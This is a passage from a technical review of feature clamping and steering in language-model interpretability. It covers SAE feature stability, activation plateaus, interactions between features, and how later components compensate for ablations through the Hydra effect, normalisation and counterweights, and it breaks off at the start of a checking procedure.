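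Stability measures how consistent the effect's direction is across contexts. If Δℓ is the vector of logit changes in one context, stability is the cosine similarity between Δℓ and the average of all such vectors, averaged over contexts. A signed version counts opposite effects against the feature, while an absolute version ignores the sign. Suppose a feature shifts the logits by the same vector in two contexts and by the negative of that vector in a third. The average points in the same direction as the first two, so the cosine similarities are 1, 1 and −1. The signed stability is 0.33 and the absolute stability is 1.

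Collateral spread is the average number of later features that change by more than 0.05. In the main comparison, Duan divides this number by the average length of Δℓ, since a feature with a strong effect can be expected to change more later features. The count includes both side effects and the later features through which the steered feature normally has its effect, so a high value isn't necessarily a fault.

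The study then tested how well statistics that require no intervention predict both quantities. Some describe the feature's encoder and decoder directions, including crowding, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. Others describe how often and how strongly the feature is active and which features are active with it. The last group describes the direct logit effect, which is how the decoder direction would change the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values for features that were not used to fit the regression. The predictions use every statistic except the strength of activation. The last column gives the best single statistic for a side effect.

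| Model | Signed stability | Number of later features changed | Best single statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Crowding, 0.466 with the number changed |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | Size of direct logit effect, 0.391 with the number changed |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | Encoder length, 0.350 with signed stability |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | Size of direct logit effect, 0.464 with the number changed |

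Averaged over eight measures of side effects, these correlations were higher than those from a feature's frequency alone or its activation strength alone. Both gains were largest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.451 over frequency and 0.386 over activation strength. They were 0.421 and 0.299 in Pythia-70M, 0.390 and 0.249 in GPT-2-small, and 0.193 and 0.182 in Gemma-2-2B.

Support for the crowding argument is mixed and differs between the two models. In GPT-2-small, features in crowded neighbourhoods changed a larger number of later features, as the first-order formula suggests. Pythia-70M's dictionary is almost as crowded (an average of 0.369, against 0.390 in GPT-2-small), and its more crowded features were less stable (a correlation of −0.360). But in Pythia-70M, the combined statistics of the directions barely predicted how many later features would change (a correlation of 0.087).

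Prediction is most useful if it lets a researcher choose well-behaved features in advance. Duan ranked features that had played no part in fitting the regression by a score that rewards high predicted stability and low predicted collateral spread. The study then steered the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features in new contexts, with 25 to 32 features in each group. These are the results for the main set of predictors in each model, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level:

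| Model | Absolute stability, top vs bottom | Collateral per unit of effect, top vs bottom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.682 vs 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2-small, and the collateral result there isn't significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. The drop in collateral change of about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because it is significant under both corrections and the two groups had nearly equal effects on the logits. In Gemma-2-2B the drop is under 4%, too small to matter much in practice. Dividing by the effect on the logits can also hide a large disturbance. When Pythia-70M's features were ranked by their direct logit effects alone, the top group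 changed more later features than the bottom group (26.9 against 22.6), but its larger effect on the logits left the ratios about equal.

The stability figures differ far more between models than between the top and bottom groups. A likely reason is the number of layers left after the edit, which is one in Pythia-70M, four in GPT-2-small, thirteen in Gemma-2-2B and fifteen in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap gⱼ·v depends on the context, and the context can affect it at more points when more layers follow the edit. But the models differ in other ways too, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

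These edits were small. The KL divergence averaged 0.007 or less where Duan reports it. Researchers who clamp a feature at several times its maximum usually want to change what the model writes. At twice the original strength, GPT-2-small's top-ranked features were still more stable, but their collateral spread was no longer significantly lower. The screening results may therefore not hold for large clamps.

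### Activation plateaus

The first-order prediction fails badly if a later layer hardly responds to a small change and then responds abruptly to a slightly larger one. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues' *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) looked for this pattern in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the activations A and B that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer. They ran the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) in place of A, raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

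One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". As α rose, the final activation barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. For similar prompts, such as two sentences that differ only in describing a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the curve was close to a straight line, perhaps because both activations lay in the same region.

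Training produces plateaus. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became steeper in the middle as training went on. They were also steeper in larger models. Hundreds of internal gates in Qwen2-0.5B changed sign on the way from one prompt to the other, but the output usually jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families of models but not in Gemma.

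A gradient measured on a plateau is close to zero, so it makes a feature look as if it has almost no influence, even if a somewhat larger clamp would change the output completely. A gradient measured at the edge of a plateau overstates the feature's influence, because the effect soon levels off. This is a good reason to clamp at a series of values and plot the response. Plateaus may also partly explain why Templeton and colleagues usually needed values outside the observed range to get interesting results. This is compatible with their own explanation, that related features normally act together.

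Later features can respond proportionally under some conditions even if they plateau under others. Ahmad and colleagues found a proportional response for doses between +1 and −1, but their paired statements differed in only one fact, and Janiak and colleagues also got nearly straight lines when their prompts were similar. The number of layers between the clamp and the measurement also matters. In Qwen2-1.5B, replacing the activation after the seventh layer produced a smoother jump than replacing it after the first. The first-order prediction is therefore safest for a small clamp applied only a few layers before the measurement.

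### Does the network treat feature directions differently?

One proposed explanation for plateaus is error correction. Under the superposition hypothesis, feature directions overlap slightly, so each active feature produces some activity along many others. Later layers can compute reliably only if something suppresses this interference while preserving the signal from active features. If the network corrects errors this way, its response to a disturbance should depend on whether the disturbance lies along a feature direction.

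Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pure directions with mixtures of them. They rotated the last token's activation in layer 2 towards a chosen direction, which keeps its norm the same, and measured how far the activation moved in the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they found the smallest angle at which the median movement over 30 short texts passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that both directions could reach on their own. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

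Let x and y be the parts of the disturbance along the two directions, each measured in units of the disturbance that is just enough to pass the threshold in that direction alone. The researchers fitted the mixtures that are just enough with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is a circle in these units, so a mixture needs the same total length as a pure direction. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and a mixture has to be longer. For an equal mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), so the total length is 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3. It approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity, the limit in which the two directions have entirely separate thresholds.

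The researchers measured p for six types of direction in Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE decoder directions of the most active features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO: directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
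| Mean difference between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA: main axes of variation of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The most informative control uses differences between random pairs of texts. The researchers built these directions in the same way as the contrastive ones, except that the paired texts had no concept in common, and p was about 2. The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and changes to the layers, the threshold and the measure of response, the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.

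A value of p above 2 matters because it could let a network favour all its features even when it has more features than dimensions. With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher than 2.3, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact feature directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

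This is good evidence that the network treats these directions differently from their mixtures, but weaker evidence that it does so to correct errors. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness to noise, or a tendency of later layers to bring unusual activations back towards familiar ones. A high p also isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

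The effect is also modest for clamping. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two features needs a disturbance only about 5% larger than a pure feature does. Sensitivity varies far more between individual directions, with the most responsive up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. Two clamps of the same size can therefore have very different effects on later layers, and a researcher can't conclude much from either result without trying a range of sizes.

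### Activations assembled from SAE features

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of features. To test whether GPT-2-small processes any plausible sum of features normally, Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations. They started from a real activation and replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, keeping the coefficients. In a more careful version, they also matched each feature's cosine similarity to the strongest feature in the activation.

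In the first experiment, the researchers pushed real activations in layer 1 towards various targets in steps of equal length and noted where the final layer's activation changed fastest. This happened after 41.1 steps on average when the target was another real activation and after 52.5 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Assembled activations matched only for frequency gave 49.6, close to the random points, while more carefully assembled ones gave 43.5. Part of that improvement arose because the carefully assembled activations lay closer to the starting points. When the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the way to the target, the gap between the two kinds of assembled activations was much smaller.

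The second experiment pushed the assembled activations in random directions. Real activations had clear plateaus around them. The carefully assembled activations were no more resistant to these pushes than random points, and activations matched only for frequency were the least resistant. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the gap between real and assembled activations.

A combination of features can thus resemble a real activation when used as a target but be less robust than one. A clamp is a much smaller edit because it changes one coefficient and leaves the other coefficients and the error term unchanged. But it also creates a combination that the network may not have produced by itself, and the result suggests that noise added to such a combination may disturb later layers more easily. To check, a researcher can add the same small amount of noise to the clean and the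 clamped activation and compare how much the final layer's activations change.

### The same feature in different contexts

The overlap gⱼ·v in the first-order formula depends on the activation at which one measures the gradient, so it can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the consequences in Gemma-2-2B by removing one active feature at a time after layer 12, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and comparing the resulting vectors of logit changes. Their baseline was the SAE's reconstruction with the feature still in it, so that reconstruction error didn't count as an effect. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

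The researchers distinguished two roles a feature can have. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. To find value-like features, they looked for those needed to change the country the model associates with a city. For pointer-like features, they took those active on at least 90% of the prompts in one of four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules, and translation.

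Hardly any feature had the same effect everywhere. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of a further 14% to 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had some simpler structure and mostly varied within a few directions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three had a consistent direction and three varied within a few directions. Another 74 had scattered effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers defined. The exact counts depend on the thresholds for each pattern, but a consistent direction would probably be uncommon under any reasonable threshold. Duan also found low stability after the same layer of the same model, using a different SAE and adding features instead of removing them.

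A feature can be important even if its effect has no consistent direction. In the word-matching task, removing nine features of one SAE together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. None of the nine important features had a consistent effect on the logits. This makes sense for a feature that helps to copy words, since it has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

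Whether such a feature seems to matter can therefore depend on the choice of measure. If a researcher averages each word's logit change over prompts, the rises for "apple" and "car" both shrink towards zero as more words enter the sample. Measuring the logit of the correct answer in each prompt would keep the effect visible. Averaging can also hide a clamp's effect on later SAE features, because the clamp may change different features in each prompt while serving the same function.

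### Features in combination

Even within one prompt, the effect of a clamp may depend on which other features are active. Suppose removing feature A lowers the logit of the right answer by 2, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. The separate effects add up to 3, so the remaining 2 comes from an interaction between A and B, which a first-order prediction leaves out.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured the size of interactions between SAE features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active features and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They then fitted a model in which each feature has a fixed effect and the effects add up, and used the share of variation in the output that this model fails to explain as their measure of interaction. They applied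 this measure to six tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, in three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B).

Across the 18 combinations of task and model, adding up individual effects left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, even though the subsets removed half of the strongest features on average. Allowing for interactions between pairs improved the ranking of new subsets in all 18 cases. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine cases, as expected if the first-order formula works best for small changes.

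The result depends partly on the SAE's choice of directions. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same space. The unexplained share was higher for the mixtures in every case. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 12.0% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the SAE features. Joint effects are therefore easier to predict from SAE features than from arbitrary mixtures of them, which fits the finding that p is above 2 for SAE directions.

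These results don't contradict those of Hoang and colleagues, because each additive model covers a single prompt. The network can respond almost linearly to changes around one activation and have quite different gradients around another. So it is reasonable to add up effects measured on the same prompt, but not to assume that a feature will have the same effect on another prompt.

Interactions are usually larger when more layers follow. In Mistral-7B, the unexplained share for a simple copying task fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. In GPT-2-small, it fell from 29.8% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10. Llama-3.1 8B was an exception on this task: the share rose from 20.0% at layer 8 to 25.6% at layer 27.

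Effects were also not additive when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 features, each in a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Summing the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. Unlike the other experiments, this one adds features that may not have been active, its edits in earlier layers change the activations that later edits act on, and it measures accuracy, which changes only when the model's preferred answer does. But it is closer to how people use clamps in practice, so testing clamps individually is a poor way to predict what several will do together.

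### What changes and what persists

At the clamped layer, the edit changes only the chosen component. But re-encoding the edited vector may also change other SAE coefficients, because the encoder computes them from the whole vector. Features whose encoder directions overlap with the clamped direction can therefore appear to rise or fall before any later layer has run.

The clamp changes which features are active in later layers and how strongly. It can also change how they respond to further edits, because the gradient gⱼ at h + sv may differ from the gradient at h. It doesn't change the functions φⱼ from the clamped layer's activations to later features, since those depend on the weights and the rest of the input. A later feature that becomes active on unusual text during a clamp hasn't acquired a new meaning, because the same function is being evaluated at a point that this text wouldn't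 otherwise have produced.

Clamping a feature can change the correlations between later features without changing their directions. Suppose two later features both rise with the clamped feature and have nothing else in common. They are correlated across inputs in clean runs, but the correlation disappears when the clamp holds their common cause at one value. A map of which features are active together could therefore look quite different under a clamp, even though the network has learned nothing.

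## Checking whether later components compensate

Later components may respond to a clamp by offsetting its effect. If they do, the output changes little even when the clamped component contributed a lot to the clean run, and a researcher who looks only at the output will wrongly conclude that the component is unimportant.

Compensation is well studied in GPT-2-small on the task described earlier, naming which of two people receives an object. Three attention heads, which are components that copy information from one token to another, help write the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the right name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits. Eight other heads make up for much of the loss. Ablating these eight together with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their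 separate effects.

### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a clamp on a logit is the change in the logit when every later component can respond to the clamp. The direct effect is the change that would occur if all other components kept their clean outputs.

The direct effect is easy to compute because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. For a fixed scale of the final normalisation, each logit is a weighted sum of the stream's entries plus a constant, so a researcher can split it into one contribution per component. The direct effect is the change in the clamped component's own contribution. Compensation is the difference:

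compensation = total effect − direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output with one that adds nothing has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the network have restored 60% of the loss. The table shows this case and three others.

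| What happens after the clamp | Direct effect | Total effect | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Later components offset part of the loss | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| They offset more than the loss | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| They work worse without their usual input | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair. Breakage and repair can also occur together, and the formula gives only their sum. If clamping a component makes later components that needed its output contribute 0.4 less, while others contribute 0.4 more, the formula gives a compensation of zero.

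The formula is of little use for early layers. These layers affect the output mainly through later layers, so clamping them can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. The difference between the two effects mostly reflects the ordinary flow of information through the network rather than compensation.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison of the two effects in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 32-layer version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts whose answer is a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared every layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

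McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also removes input to later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In their main example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

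They also found a different kind of response in the late MLP layers. In ordinary runs, many of these layers lower the logit of the preferred answer, which the researchers call erasure. They lowered it by less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the loss at the middle layers. At layer 23, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers.

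Erasure and backup can look alike when a component is removed. In two small example circuits, one component normally adds 1 to the output. In the erasure circuit, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, so the output is 0 with or without the first component. In the backup circuit, the later component adds nothing while the first one works and adds 1 when it is missing, so the output is always 1. Removing the first component has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0 in both circuits. The circuits differ in the clean run, where the later component contributes −1 in the erasure circuit and 0 in the backup circuit.

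Compensation doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensates.

### The final normalisation and a few late neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, replacing each head's output with one from unrelated text. In several model families, many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects. This was true even of heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which has no attention or MLP layer after it.

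The explanation lies in the final normalisation, LayerNorm in these models. It divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the divisor falls to a smaller number S′ and the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing but the normalisation after it,

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × clean logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

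Suppose the clean logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the normalisation has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07 even though the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they set a head's output to zero.

They measured the ratio for one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 98.75% when they used its mean output, and on 100% when they used zero. This is probably because the rest of the stream is predicting the same token as the head, so the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and removing it shortens the stream.

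Across many layers, the normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because the shares for single tokens were often extreme, and Rushing and Nanda capped them at 0% and 100% before averaging. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is best read as a sign that researchers can't ignore the normalisation.

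The rest of the compensation came from later heads and MLP layers, and a few neurons accounted for much of the MLP layers' share. When the researchers ablated one head just before the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in that layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation, like the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla. But the neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

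The amount of compensation also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Counterweights and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent compensation has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the clamped component in the clean run, and that the clamp only removes what they were opposing. They tested this on the true-or-false task with the doses described earlier, where +1 is the clean run, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's value.

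They called the one or two neurons clamped in each model the core, and measured its share of the verdict by replacing its values with its partner's. In Llama-3-8B, for example, this reduced the verdict's strength, summed over a true and a false statement, by 52.7%, from 7.78 to 3.67.

They then searched the models' weights for other directions that might respond to the core. They looked for neurons and parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, such as "fake" or "genuine". They fixed this list before running any doses. It contained 81 directions that come after the core and so could respond to it.

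To measure what a direction does at each dose, the researchers used one intervention inside another:

1. They clamped the core to the chosen dose, on both the statement and its partner.
2. With the core clamped, they recorded the direction's activation on the partner statement.
3. They ran the original statement again with the core still clamped, and gave the direction the activation recorded in step 2.
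4. They subtracted the strength of the verdict in this run from its strength with only the core clamped.

Suppose the right verdict leads by 4 logits in the clean run and by 4.5 after the direction is set to its partner's value. The direction's contribution is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so it reduces the lead. Suppose also that clamping the core reduces the lead to 1, and that setting the direction to its partner's value under the same clamp reduces it to 0.8. The contribution is then 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, so the direction adds to the lead. The core is at the same dose in both runs of each comparison, so its own effect cancels. Each contribution is a total effect, because components after the direction can respond to the change.

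Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution E of most directions changes almost in a straight line with the dose λ:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction depends on the core, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core no longer distinguishes the two statements. The researchers call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

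One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, for example, has an "own" value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the clean run, −0.39 at dose 0 and about 0 at dose −1. The measured values at the two ends were within 0.05 of the line. An ablation study would have reported that this neuron compensated, but its contribution against the verdict had only shrunk to about zero.

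| Model | Core neurons | Core's share of the verdict | Directions with a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the other 13 directions, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the researchers chose the directions, so it is weak evidence about the models as a whole.

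The researchers fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The table's last column gives the share of the variation at these new doses that the lines predicted. The typical error was about 9% of the range of a direction's contribution.

Because the new doses lie between the old ones, this tests whether the response is smooth more than whether it is straight. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points did better still. So the response bends measurably, though adding a curved term changed the slopes by only 0.6% to 2.5%. The count of 68 refers to directions whose slope isn't zero, which is a weaker condition than a good fit. For one of Mistral's larger counterweights, the line fitted the measurements at the original doses fairly well but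 predicted those at the new doses no better than a constant would have.

At the strongest doses, many components that had opposed the right verdict began to support it. In Gemma-2-9B, the leading counterweight's contribution, summed over true and false statements, went from −2.1 in the clean run to +3.9 at dose −7. These components still have the same function of opposing whatever the core favours, which means they support the right verdict once the core favours the wrong one.

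Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2-small's name task, where other researchers had identified the heads involved. They clamped two of the main heads, both in layer 9, and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven of the ten followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had classified five of them as backups. The strongest was a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. Its slope of −0.886 was seven times as steep as the next.

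Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response because it received the core's signal mainly through the strong suppressing head, which was also responding to the clamp. When the researchers clamped the suppressing head too, the curve became almost straight, and a line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%. A curved response therefore doesn't prove that a component switches on to compensate, since the curve may come from another component in between.

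### Reaction to damage or release of opposition?

McGrath and colleagues describe language models as actively repairing themselves, and Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that start working when the main heads are missing. Ahmad and colleagues instead interpret compensation as the passive release of opposition that was already present. These accounts predict different results in some experiments but not others.

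Suppose component P contributes 2 to the output in the clean run. One possible backup contributes 1 minus half of P's contribution. Another contributes 1 if P contributes less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| P's contribution | Proportional backup | Backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean run) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With either backup, removing P lowers the output from 2 to 1, removing the backup alone does nothing, and removing both lowers the output to 0. The joint loss is therefore twice the sum of the separate losses. Gong and colleagues found a similar ratio, 1.9, in GPT-2-small, which is strong evidence of compensation but doesn't show whether the backup responds proportionally or at a threshold. Only a partial clamp can distinguish the two, and the partial-clamp results favour a proportional response. Most of the measured directions responded to even small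 changes in the core, whereas a backup with a threshold would have stayed at its clean value until the change was large enough and then jumped.

A second result counts against a general reaction to damage. Gong and colleagues searched GPT-2-small for other sets of three heads, at a similar depth to the three main heads, whose removal did about as much damage. After each removal, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each had become. A known backup ranked above another head in 94% of comparisons when they removed the main heads, but in 40%, no better than chance, when they removed the substitutes. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, which fits both a fixed connection and a dedicated reserve.

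The weights also suggest that the connections exist before any clamp. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output direction matches each later direction's input weights. The closer the match, the larger the slope tended to be (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). However, the match was about equally correlated with the later direction's effect in the clean run, so it isn't specific evidence about the response to clamping. The main counterweights also responded the same way in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions.

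"Release of opposition" is still a loose description of some of these directions. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral-7B has an "own" value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost 0 in the clean run, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.19 at dose −1. It counts as a counterweight, but someone comparing only the clean run with an ablation would call it a dormant backup. Either the core was suppressing it or it takes over when the core fails. For such neurons the disagreement is partly about wording, and it is more informative that they show no sign of a threshold.

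In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much compensation comes from the loss of opposition that was visible in the clean run. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2-small, the compensation totalled 0.97 logits. Heads already known to suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this, or about a third, all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final normalisation for 0.14. The 0.51 isn't necessarily a reserve, because it is a net change and may include the effect of less familiar components that also stopped opposing the answer.

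The amount of compensation also depends on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from Pythia models to cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits in each. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the one with 12 billion restored only about 0.12. In the clean run, suppressing heads opposed the right name by about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. If compensation happens largely because these heads oppose the right name less, a model with less opposition should recover less. A correction for compensation measured in a small model may therefore be far too large for a bigger one.

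The straight-line response may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Replacement values from random text give random doses, so even a component with a perfectly regular response would compensate irregularly. Nobody has tested how much of the noise this accounts for. A test would require measuring doses in ordinary text, which usually has no matched partner to define them.

The evidence for the affine law is limited mainly because, apart from the name task in one small model, it comes from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token. The directions measured also had outputs that match recognisable words, so a backup without such an output would have been left out. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with no connection to the core in the clean run might still switch on after an ablation. Their results make this unlikely for most of the directions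 they measured. Whether it explains the growth of attention layer 20 in Chinchilla, for instance, remains open because McGrath and colleagues didn't vary the dose. It is also unclear what happens over longer outputs, where a model can correct itself in the text it writes.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to the final normalisation, compared with 30% in the earlier study. The two figures come from different interventions and measure different things, so they don't conflict.

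Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with its value for the opposite verdict, which need not. If a clamp adds s times a direction v of length one to the stream h, the squared length becomes

‖h + sv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2s(h·v) + s².

Suppose the component along v is 2 for a true statement and −2 for its false partner, and the rest of the stream has length 3. The clean length is √13, or about 3.6. Deleting the component means s = −2, which reduces the length to 3, so the normalisation enlarges everything else by 20%. Swapping it for the partner's value means s = −4, which leaves the length at 3.6. At dose −3, s is −8 and the length grows to 6.7, so the normalisation shrinks everything else by almost half.

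Real streams changed less than this, but the pattern was similar. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked, the ratio S/S′ was between 0.99 and 1.08 at dose −1. At dose −7, it had fallen to 0.93 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B on true statements, so the stream had become longer.

The two studies also measured different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured the effect on the whole logit, where a rescaling of 2% can add 0.2 to a logit of 10 and offset much of a head's loss of 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the change in one neuron's contribution comes from rescaling. Rescaling can change that contribution by at most (S/S′ − 1) times its clean value. For the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B, the clean contribution was −2.86 and the ratio was 0.89, so rescaling could account for at most 0.31 of the actual rise of 6.94, which gives the 4.5%.

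This was the highest of twelve such estimates, covering one neuron in each of three models. In six of the twelve, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. But Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't extend to deletion. A researcher who clamps to zero or the mean still has to control for the normalisation.

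### A procedure for checking

These experiments suggest the following steps for a clamp that seems to have little effect.

1. Measure the direct effect as well as the total effect. A total effect much smaller than the direct one is a sign of compensation. If the component is in an early layer and has almost no direct effect, go straight to step 4.
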